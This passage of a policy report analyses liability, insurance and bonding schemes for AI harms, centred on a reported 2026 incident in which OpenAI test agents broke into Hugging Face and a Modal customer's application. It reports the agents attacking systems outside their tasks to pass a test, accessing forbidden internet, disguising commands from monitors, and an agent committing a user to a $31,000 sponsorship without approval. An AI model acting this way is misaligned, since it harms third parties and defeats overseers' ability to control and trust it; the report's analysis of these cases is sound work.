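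METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The report is good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI was careless, because it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or several earlier incidents.

The warning signs matter more for negligence. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related outage in July didn't know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Lawfare observed that OpenAI's disclosure did not describe the failure as negligence. But a court could find a company careless for continuing a dangerous test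 after warnings like these, even if nobody predicted the exact attack.

### Who could owe what to whom

| Possible claimant | Possible claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Cost of investigating and repairing the intrusion, from OpenAI | The loss is mostly financial, and the anti-hacking statute requires intent |
| Owners of the five customer datasets that the agents accessed | Damages from OpenAI, or from Hugging Face for poor security | Proving a loss, and any limits in Hugging Face's terms |
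| A customer of Modal, another cloud platform, whose application the agents took over | Damages from OpenAI | The loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit |
| California | Civil penalties, restitution and profits from OpenAI | Counting violations, and showing that the testing was a public nuisance |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on hacking, allows both criminal charges and civil claims. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime. But according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, the statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. In Britain, a 1990 act may not cover the careless release of a system that can hack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

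OpenAI might also be liable for the agents' actions by analogy with employment law. An expert quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* said that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken in. Employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but usually not for what they do for their own purposes, outside their work. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they carried it out to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. No court has decided which of those facts matters more for software.

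Weaknesses in Hugging Face's security might reduce any damages it is awarded. The agents used credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and flaws in the platform's own software, so OpenAI could argue that others share the blame. The dispute may never reach a court, because Hugging Face's chief executive said the company wouldn't take legal action for now. eNCA reports that he wanted lawmakers to deal with the problem instead.

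Europe's new directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals, and only for harm caused by products that have reached the market. Hugging Face is a company, and the model that led the attack was for internal use and was never released.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

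The two sides also disagree about who noticed the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI's published account says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face a day later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, which the company made public on 16 July. In any of these versions, OpenAI did not recognise the attack until it was over.

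*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a good political argument, but it is only a partial legal defence, because American courts have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, so it doesn't need to prove negligence as such. Florida's suit in June over the dangers of ChatGPT was broader. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, and it names OpenAI's chief executive personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

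The size of California's penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents, two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted 700 attacking agents, they would owe $3.5 million. In a 1973 case about deceptive sales, California's highest court counted the people who had been misled. On that basis, a million misled Californians would bring the total to $5 billion. With a range this wide, a developer has little guidance on how much to spend on monitoring.

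California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The model that led the attack was never meant for sale, and OpenAI has since locked it away, so the model may have earned nothing. Profits from customers who trusted OpenAI's safety promises could be much larger, but they would be hard to measure. A court order might do more than a claim on profits, because if a judge orders OpenAI to monitor its tests in a particular way and can fine it for disobeying, the order becomes a financially binding safety requirement.

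### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

The losses at Hugging Face seem to have been small enough for OpenAI to pay, but liability works less well for a disaster. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
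| Expected harm to society | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected payment by the firm | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The precaution would bring society a net gain of $30 million but leave the firm $15 million worse off, so the firm doesn't take it. Under strict liability, the firm would need at least $4 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

Negligence works slightly better. If the court treats the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing after a disaster. The precaution then saves the firm $10 million instead of $5 million, and a firm with $2 billion in assets would have enough reason to take it. A fine for omitting the precaution would work for a much poorer firm. If the firm is also strictly liable, the expected fine needs to be only $15 million, so a $30 million fine would be enough if inspectors caught half the omissions.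 But inspectors would have to know which precaution to look for.

Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. A company with $100 billion could pay for the disaster above ten times over, but only a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. Trout points out that expecting a government rescue caps the losses a firm expects to bear, much as limited assets do. Even a developer rich enough to pay might take too little care, because it bears the upfront cost of safety research while competitors share the results.

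A company's valuation is also a poor guide to what victims can collect. Character.AI was once valued at more than $1 billion and faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3 percent of $1 billion, subject to court approval. People with claims against a bankrupt company generally have to share what is left with its other creditors. Investors value a company on its future profits, which may disappear just when victims need the money, whether or not their lawsuits are the only cause.

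### Charging for a disaster in advance

No court can collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of uninsurable harm.

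In the example above, the firm would not pay for $9 billion of the harm from a $10 billion disaster, so it avoids an expected $90 million a year in liability. Suppose the same weakness also causes 30 small accidents a year. Punitive damages of $3 million for each would make the firm pay that $90 million. If the precaution halved both the risk of disaster and the number of small accidents, the firm would save $45 million a year in punitive damages and $5 million in expected liability for the disaster. The total equals the $50 million that society would save from the lower disaster risk, so the firm would willingly spend $20 million on the precaution.

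This works only if preventing small accidents also makes the disaster less likely. If a $1 million filter stopped all 30 accidents but did not fix the underlying weakness, the firm would avoid the $90 million without making the disaster less likely. Weil proposes setting punitive damages according to how closely the two risks are linked, with the highest damages where the sensible way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger.

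Another objection is that nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster well enough to base damages on it. A jury that chose 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent would award a tenth as much. The reply is that ordinary damages charge nothing for the uninsurable part of the risk, which is almost certainly less accurate than a jury's estimate. That is persuasive when the jury's error is modest, but a wild overestimate could close a useful business.

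American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss, and a $3 million award for a $50,000 accident would be 60 times the loss. The Court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the case. A legislature could instead pass a statute creating a separate charge payable to the state.

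The Hugging Face break-in resembles the cases Weil has in mind. The known damage was limited, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But Weil's method works only if someone sues, and Hugging Face has declined to for now. The prospect of a large award might have changed its mind, but it would also give developers another reason to hide small incidents, which is worrying if OpenAI really did disclose only about a third of its own. And if a model's first serious failure is the disaster itself, the award would come too late to help prevent it.

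### Reading fault from the log

Weil's proposal changes how much a company owes. Yao's *Acting with AI*, from June 2026, is about who should owe it. Yao would have courts study the record of what the user and the agent did and find the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. The answer depends on the kind of interaction:

- If the user controls each step, the AI system is a tool, and the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply.
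- If the user and the agent plan together, courts can borrow from the law on contractors and professional advice, which asks who controlled the work and who relied on whom.
- If the agent drifts into goals that nobody approved, the closest comparisons are an employee's frolic and a defective product.

In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. He had authorised it to seek an invitation, but it never asked him about the payment. The glove order has the same structure. Yao would expect a "Reasonable Agent" to check the user's limits, confirm important steps and keep a log, so a missing approval would count against the company that built the agent.

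This is a sensible way to separate the user's mistakes from the agent's. It is less useful for dividing blame between the software firm that runs the purchasing agent and the developer of its model, since both are on the agent's side of the conversation. It also doesn't address judgment-proof firms, and it adds little to the Hugging Face case, where there was no outside user to share the blame.

That case also shows the limits of logs as evidence. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR had to rely heavily on what it called "often-unreliable" AI agents to analyse them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran. The disguises were small, but a court that relies mainly on the log needs a copy that the agent can't alter.

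### How jurors divide the blame

In American trials, a jury often decides each party's share of the fault. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on how jurors reassign the share they would like to give to an AI. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories about accidental harm, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company supplying it (the "deployer") and the AI itself. They were then told that an AI can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

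Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI at least once, in a total of 97 sets of answers. In 71 of those sets (73 percent), at least part of the AI's share of the fault moved to the victim or the user when participants could no longer blame the AI.

The 73 percent figure is based on the assumption that the supplier should absorb all of the AI's share. If participants had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, the victim and user would also have received some of it. Compared with proportional scaling, blame shifted toward the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases, or 27 percent. Some of those shifts may be ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group divided the blame twice with the AI still included. Participants also decided alone, from short written stories, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and argue with each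 other.

The shift can be expensive for a victim. One participant first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the supplier, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI excluded, the participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the supplier and 45 to the user. If the loss was $100,000, each party paid only its own share, and the user had no money, the victim would collect $30,000 from the supplier. The victim would have collected $55,000 if the supplier had absorbed the AI's share.

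Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. The victim could then collect the full loss, minus the victim's own share, from any party at fault. In the example, the supplier would owe $75,000 and would have to recover the user's share from the user. Europe's directive allows the same approach when several companies are liable for harm from one product.

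Jurors who know the liability rule might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the last stage of the experiment, participants learned one of several liability rules and saw how the percentages of fault they assigned changed the payments. Only 10 of 258 sets of answers crossed a threshold that changed who could collect, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who saw rules without thresholds. For joint and several liability, the estimated shift in the victim's favour was 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

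Joint and several liability can still be harsh. A developer that was 1 percent at fault could have to pay the whole loss if the operator was responsible for the rest and had no money. Some developers would therefore refuse to serve small operators. Others would probably keep serving them but ask for proof that they have a tested approval step and enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm they might cause.

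## Using insurance to price and require safety

A developer that asks a software firm for proof of insurance mainly wants to be sure someone can pay after a leak. Insurance can also make a leak less likely, but that depends on the insurer. A firm with full cover and a fixed premium has little financial reason to prevent losses, so the insurer has to give it one.

### How an insurer can make a client safer

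An insurer can leave part of each loss with the client, as a deductible. In the glove example, the approval step costs $50 a year per customer and cuts the yearly chance of a $2,500 loss from 4 to 1 percent. With a deductible of $D$, the step saves the firm $0.03D$ a year, so the firm installs it only if

$$D \ge \frac{50}{0.03} \approx 1{,}667$$

That is two-thirds of the loss, which leaves the firm with little insurance. Deductibles work even less well for rare disasters. The $10,000 security test cuts the chance of a $20 million leak from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but it would be worthwhile for the firm only if the deductible were at least about $1.1 million, which a small firm couldn't pay.

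A premium that varies with risk avoids this problem because the firm pays before anything goes wrong. If the policy covers the whole $20 million, the test cuts the insurer's expected claims by $180,000, so the insurer can offer a discount worth many times the cost of the test. But if the policy pays at most $1 million, expected claims fall by only $9,000, and the insurer can't afford a discount large enough to pay for the test.

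The insurer also has to know whether the firm ran the test. A $3,000 inspection makes sense for a client that pays $200,000 a year in premiums but not for one that pays $2,000. Trout heard from people in the industry that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

Another option is to make the test a condition of cover. The insurer can refuse to sell a policy until it sees the tester's report, or sell the policy and refuse to pay if it later learns that the firm skipped the test. Checking first is better for the patients, who get nothing if the insurer rejects the claim after a leak and the firm has no money.

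Insurers sometimes promote safety beyond their own clients. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Some evidence also suggests that monitoring changes behaviour. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer under monitoring. An insurer could similarly monitor an agent's refused orders and missing approvals, as long as the operator can't edit the data.

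### When insurance reduces harm overall

In his December 2025 article, Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, asks when these efforts more than make up for clients taking less care because they are insured. He first examines why firms take too little care without insurance, and then whether insurers have the motive and the means to correct it.

If firms already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse. He therefore expects little benefit where customers are the victims, because a firm whose software keeps ordering them too many gloves will lose business anyway. He sees more potential where accidents harm outsiders, and the most where those accidents are also rare and very large, such as a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though the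 known damage was far smaller than he described.

For the developers of the most capable models, he finds several reasons to expect too little care.

| Reason for too little care | What an insurer might do | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A race for market share | Hold every developer to the same minimum | Nobody is sure what the minimum should be |
| Rivals can copy safety research | Fund research that benefits all its clients | It is unlikely to fund entirely new ways of building AI |
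| One firm's disaster would hurt the whole industry | Let developers police one another through a shared insurer | Rivals would have to trust one another |
| Firms expect government help after a disaster | Charge for the risk in advance | The charge stops at the policy limit |
| Founders are overconfident | Bring in people who price rare losses for a living | They have little data either |

He gives limited assets, the usual argument for compulsory insurance, less weight than one might expect. He concludes that a $20 billion bill could bankrupt several AI startups but not Alphabet or Microsoft. He also doubts, though this is only an intuition, that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. If the main problem is instead a race between developers, a fair premium won't fix it, because each developer faces the same trade-off as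 before. The case for insurance then rests mostly on the insurer setting conditions, inspecting and paying for research.

Whether an insurer does any of this depends on the client, the risk, the insurer and the market. Insurers give large companies more attention than small ones because one inspection protects more money. Criminals are a difficult risk because they adapt to whatever precautions the insurer demands. Long delays between a mistake and a claim weaken the incentive, because the client may have closed or changed insurers before the claim arrives.

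Competition between insurers can help safety, but it can also discourage insurers from paying for improvements. Suppose an insurer spends $10,000 helping the software firm fix its agent, which saves $6,000 a year in claims. The insurer has to keep the firm as a client for two years to come out ahead, but a rival that spent nothing can offer the newly safe firm a lower premium after the first year, a risk that an insurer without rivals doesn't face.

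### When lawyers are cheaper than safety

A liability insurer pays only if a victim can establish a claim, so it can save money by preventing leaks or by making them harder to prove. In a 2025 study of cyber insurance, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff made this a central objection to regulating AI through insurance. Trout, who favours insurance, reports their finding that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information, which reduced clients' liability but increased the risk of harm. American law generally lets companies keep their communications with lawyers confidential. If lawyers run the investigation of a leak, victims may have no report to use in court, and engineers may have none to learn from.

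Suppose the software firm has a 2 percent chance each year of a leak that does $2 million of harm to patients. Under a negligence rule, the patients would have a 50 percent chance of proving that the firm was careless. A $12,000 security fix would halve the chance of a leak. Paying lawyers $5,000 to manage the firm's records would cut the patients' chance of proving carelessness to 20 percent.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
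|---|---|---|
| Insurer's expected payments | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Saving from the $12,000 security fix | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Saving from the $5,000 legal work | $12,000 | $0 |

Under negligence, the insurer pays lawyers to hide the firm's carelessness instead of paying to fix the problem. Under strict liability, the firm is liable whether or not it was careless, so the insurer pays for the fix. This is the main reason Trout thinks strict liability and insurance work well together. He agrees with his critics that legal manoeuvring is a danger, and describes it as the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail.

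Strict liability only partly solves the problem, because the patients still have to prove that this firm's agent caused the leak. A missing log would therefore still save the insurer money unless the court counts it against the operator.

The law also has to be reasonably stable. An insurer can't price a policy, or decide which precautions are worth paying for, if it can't predict what courts will make its clients pay. This makes the United States a difficult place to start, because its liability rules for AI are unsettled.

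Cyber insurance is a good guide to how insurers would treat the dental software firm, because both kinds of coverage involve small policies, fast-changing technology and harm that victims may never notice. It is a weaker guide to a disaster at a large developer, which would be hard to hide and which an insurer with $2 billion at stake would have much more reason to prevent.

Near misses are easier to hide than accidents, and the Hugging Face case suggests how insurance could both encourage safety and discourage disclosure. An insurer with billions at risk would have wanted to know about the monitoring alert on 27 June, and might have insisted that OpenAI stop the test. After the attack, the same insurer might have advised OpenAI to publish as little as possible, since California's complaint cites the company's own admissions. A legal duty to report incidents would limit the pressure to withhold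 information without weakening the insurer's incentive to prevent harm.

Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism also fits other kinds of insurance. Trout cites one study which found that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and another which found that insurers coached employers mainly on avoiding discrimination lawsuits rather than on running a fairer workplace. These examples are a good reason to check what an insurer does for its clients before assuming that a policy makes anyone safer.

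### Why mutual insurers may do better

A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so when claims fall, the savings go to them instead of to outside shareholders. Both the insurer and its clients therefore gain from a precaution that costs less than it saves. The members also understand one another's work and can press a firm that neglects safety to improve.

Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals. Even sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. Selection may explain some of this, though, because careful firms have more reason to form a mutual, and less careful ones may prefer an insurer that asks fewer questions.

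A mutual for frontier developers would have very few members. If five developers each paid 8 percent of a $2 billion limit, the mutual would collect $800 million a year. It would need two and a half years without a claim to save enough for one full payout, so it would have to start with capital or buy insurance of its own. The members would also be competitors, and might use the mutual's rules to slow down a rival.

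A single insurer for the whole industry has another drawback under negligence. Courts often judge a company against normal practice in its industry, so the insurer can keep claims low by making sure that no developer raises the standard. It would still want each developer to meet current practice, but it would have less interest in research that made current practice look careless. This is another reason to prefer strict liability.

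### The market in late 2026

Many existing policies don't mention AI. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers software firms whose mistakes cost their customers money, might pay for the gloves. General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage, and some cyber policies might cover the leaked records. According to Trout, brokers in 2025 generally expected such policies to cover most of the AI losses they had seen. Courts also tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour.

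Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that thousands of general liability policies now carry a standard generative AI exclusion from ISO, which writes policy wording that many American insurers use. In August, Rosanes (2026) put the number of exclusion records at 2,369 in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, and found no replacement among "admitted" products, which come from state-licensed insurers. The United States has about six million businesses with employees, so a few thousand exclusions would affect only a small share of them. But the number may be growing, and Lucas (2026) describes exclusions spreading through errors-and-omissions policies too in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

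Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could also cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

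When an insurer excludes a risk, a firm has more reason to be careful if it knows it has lost cover and could pay claims itself. A firm that hasn't read the new clause will be no more careful than before, and if it has few assets, its victims may go unpaid.

Some insurers now sell separate AI policies. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes one for American businesses that use agents, available from 1 January 2027. It applies after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or exposing data. It may cover:

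- investigating and containing the incident;
- correcting or withdrawing faulty output;
- money lost through manipulation or unapproved actions;
- runaway charges for AI use, including charges run up with stolen credentials;
- legal claims by others, and some fines and punitive damages where the law allows.

The glove order fits the definition well because the agent acted without a required approval. But it is also the kind of breach a deposit would penalise. If the policy repays the loss in full and the premium doesn't change, the business has less reason to fix the approval step. Cover for fines is a bigger worry. A developer may take a precaution to avoid a $30 million fine, but it has much less reason to if an insurer would pay the fine and charges careful and careless developers the same premium.

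AIUC insures only operators that pass the tests for its own certificate, AIUC-1. This gives operators a clear reason to meet the standard, but no reason to exceed it unless they also pay lower premiums for safer agents. Trout also lists Armilla, Testudo, Chubb and Munich Re among the companies offering AI insurance. As of 2025, these products covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers.

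Policy limits matter as much as exclusions. Most cyber policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes, and insurers commonly cap what they pay for a single mistake, however many people sue over it. Suppose the software firm's policy pays at most $5 million per mistake, and one flaw causes $20 million of harm across 200 dental practices. The practices lose an average of $100,000 each, and the policy covers an average of $25,000 of that.

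Demand is also uncertain. Businesses recognise the risk, but the head of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty expects difficult conversations about budgets (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

Some policymakers see insurers' retreat from AI as an economic problem. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, makes four proposals for building a robust American market, with insurance as an "accelerator, not a brake" on adoption. A subsidy that made cover cheap for every operator would speed up adoption but weaken the reward for being safe. To make adoption both faster and safer, a policy would have to preserve the difference in premiums between safe and unsafe operators.

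### What insurers know about the risk

Insurers usually set prices from past claims. For a new risk, they often sell small policies with many exclusions and wait for claims. This works for insuring glove orders, since a few thousand customers will produce dozens of claims a year.

Insurers can't use past losses to price the risk of an AI disaster. To be 95 percent sure that a developer's yearly chance of causing one is below 1 percent, an insurer would need about 300 years of experience without a disaster. Five developers would take 60 years to provide that, and the technology would have changed long before then. The insurer has to rely instead on safety tests, reports of smaller incidents and models of how an accident might unfold.

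Ordinary security checks may not help much. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Her company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, so she benefits if they believe this. But if the figure is roughly right, an insurer that asks only about passwords and backups will learn little about a client's AI agents.

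Lack of data makes cover expensive. Trout gives typical premiums as a share of the policy limit and, drawing on conversations with insurers, reports what they might charge a frontier developer for up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover.

| Type of cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Cost for a $300 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05 to 0.5% | $150,000 to $1.5 million |
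| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3 to 3% | $900,000 to $9 million |
| Catastrophes at a frontier developer | About 6 to 10% | $18 million to $30 million |

A premium this high can obscure the financial reward for safety. Suppose the real chance of a full $300 million payout is 1 percent a year, and a safety programme halves it. Expected claims fall by $1.5 million a year, which is small next to a $24 million premium. If most of the premium reflects the insurer's uncertainty, a careful developer will pay nearly as much as a careless one until the insurer can tell them apart.

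Premiums vary with behaviour in some older markets, such as car insurance that monitors driving. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing. This forecast is about agents in general and doesn't establish that a safer agent gets a lower premium. The software firm could find out by requesting two quotes, one with a tested approval step and one without.

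### Two kinds of insurance requirement

Firms that underestimate a risk, or expect somebody else to pay for it, won't voluntarily buy enough insurance. Trout therefore wants to require it, but he thinks the obvious version of that requirement would achieve little. He compares a broad, shallow requirement with a narrow, deep one.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
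| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for the named catastrophes |
| Self-insurance through a subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating |
| Likely insurers | Several competing companies | One specialist, ideally a mutual |

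He expects that under the broad version, insurers would compete for new clients, exclude the worst risks and wait for claims data. The largest developers would insure themselves through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. They would pay premiums to a company they own, and no outsider would inspect their models or question their plans.

The narrow version would force somebody to study the catastrophic risks in advance, since a single claim could cost billions. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer that much cover. He suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten them with a more expensive joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the government makes insurance companies share the risk. He thinks it would probably invest less in prevention than a mutual, but still considers it a good second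 choice.

Banning captives is the most important part of this design because it brings in somebody who can say no to the developer. A mutual with only one or two large members would be close to a captive, so the requirement should also limit any one member's votes.

The narrow version wouldn't help the dental patients, because the software firm isn't a frontier developer. With $100,000 in assets, the firm can't pay for a $2 million leak. A modest insurance requirement for operators that handle medical records would at least get the patients some money, as compulsory car insurance does for people injured on the road. It might also improve safety if the insurer checked a few basic controls before selling the policy. A government could adopt both requirements, since they solve different problems.

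### Where commercial cover runs out

The largest commercial policies pay a few billion dollars. A company with several of them might have coverage in the low tens of billions, and Trout puts the ceiling at about $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to cover losses, and they need it for hurricanes, fires and car accidents as well as AI.

A limit can be far below the ceiling and still be too low to change a developer's decision. In the liability example, a developer with $1 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. With $2 billion of cover, taking the precaution lowers a fair premium by $10 million and the expected payments from the developer's own assets by $5 million. The total saving of $15 million is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips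 it. The developer would need at least $3 billion of cover for the savings to match the cost.

Even an insurer with $20 billion at stake has too little incentive to reduce the risk of the largest disasters. Halving a 1 percent annual chance of $1 trillion in harm is worth $5 billion a year to society, but it would save the insurer only $100 million a year. The insurer may still do some good, since precautions against a $10 billion disaster could also make a much larger one less likely. For losses above the ceiling, Trout has proposed elsewhere that the government charge developers a premium based on risk. However, governments have a poor record of setting such premiums, as he acknowledges in the case of American flood insurance.

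### Pricing, lobbying and crowding out regulation

Critics of compulsory insurance for frontier AI doubt that anyone can price the risk. Trout's review of past catastrophes finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths fairly well, because they knew such events could happen, but that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them. He points out that governments and markets didn't foresee those either. He wants insurers to search systematically for new threats, since even a rough model of a known danger is better than none.

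A premium can also be wrong overall and still give the right incentive. If a test prevents $5 million of expected harm, the incentive is right if the premium falls by about $5 million, whether from $20 million or $40 million. But the right discount is hard to set because nobody knows how much a particular safety test reduces the chance of a catastrophe. An insurer could well reward tests that are easy to pass and do little. The pricing objection is therefore strongest against schemes that rely on discounts, and weaker against those that let the insurer inspect a developer and refuse to cover it.

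One objection to compulsory insurance is that it would create a powerful group that lobbies over the rules. That may be useful if insurers push for safety, as they did with airbags. A mutual owned by AI developers would want to prevent disasters, but weaker liability laws would cut its members' premiums, as safer models would. Lawmakers should therefore expect it to lobby for weaker liability laws as well as for safety.

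Insurance could also crowd out regulation if lawmakers believed they had already dealt with the problem. An insurer can raise a premium or cancel a policy, but it can't itself order a company to hand over evidence or shut down a dangerous model. In Trout's own account of nuclear safety, regulators who can revoke a plant's licence play an important role. A law could automatically suspend a developer's right to train larger models when its policy is cancelled, and require the insurer to send its inspection reports to the regulator. Developers would then have a reason to hide problems from their insurer, so the law would also need to penalise concealment.

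## Measuring whether such schemes reduce harm

The number of operators with insurance, certificates or deposits does not show whether a scheme reduces harm. If a government required operators to insure their agents, 5,000 might buy policies within a year, but patients would be safer only if fewer of their records leaked or each leak did less damage. Forfeitures are even harder to interpret, because a drop could mean that operators have become more careful or that auditors have stopped looking.

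The experiments on AI agents described earlier took place in simulated markets, towns and games. The best evidence on how real companies respond comes from other industries, where researchers have counted leaks, crashes and abandoned wells.

### What to count and compare

Suppose unauthorised orders fall from 100 a year to 70 after a group of operators post deposits. The deposits may have helped, but so may a better model that came out the same year. To tell the difference, an evaluator needs similar operators without deposits. If $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the harms before and after in the group with deposits, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the harms in the comparison group, then

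$$\text{effect} = (T_1 - T_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

If bad orders in the comparison group fell from 100 to 85, the estimated effect of the deposits is a reduction of 15, half the simple before-and-after estimate.

This assumes that harm in both groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme. That is easier to believe if a regulator brings operators into the scheme month by month, in an order unrelated to their safety, and uses those still waiting as the comparison group. A faulty model update, for example, would then affect both groups.

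Better detection can hide a real fall in harm. Suppose 100 harms occur in a year and monitors find 40 percent of them. A new scheme cuts the harms to 70 but also raises the share that monitors find to 70 percent. The recorded count rises from 40 to 49, although harm has fallen by 30 percent. An evaluator can avoid this error by monitoring the groups with and without the scheme in the same way, or by using a source that the scheme doesn't affect, such as customers' card statements. The evaluator can also plant fake unauthorised orders and see how many the monitors find.

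The evaluator should keep counting harms from operators that leave the scheme. If a deposit drives careless operators to another payment system, the average remaining operator will look safer even if total harm stays the same.

### Bonds on Texas oil wells

When an oil well stops producing, its owner has to plug it to stop methane and polluted water from escaping. This typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the state inherits an "orphan" well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond or similar guarantee, which the state could claim if the producer failed to clean up.

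In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the effect of the bond requirement by comparing producers already subject to it with those it had not yet reached. The rule applied to each producer from its first annual licence renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose theirs, and those with different months had similar output. Output at the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent once they had to post bonds. The same test in neighbouring years found no clear change.

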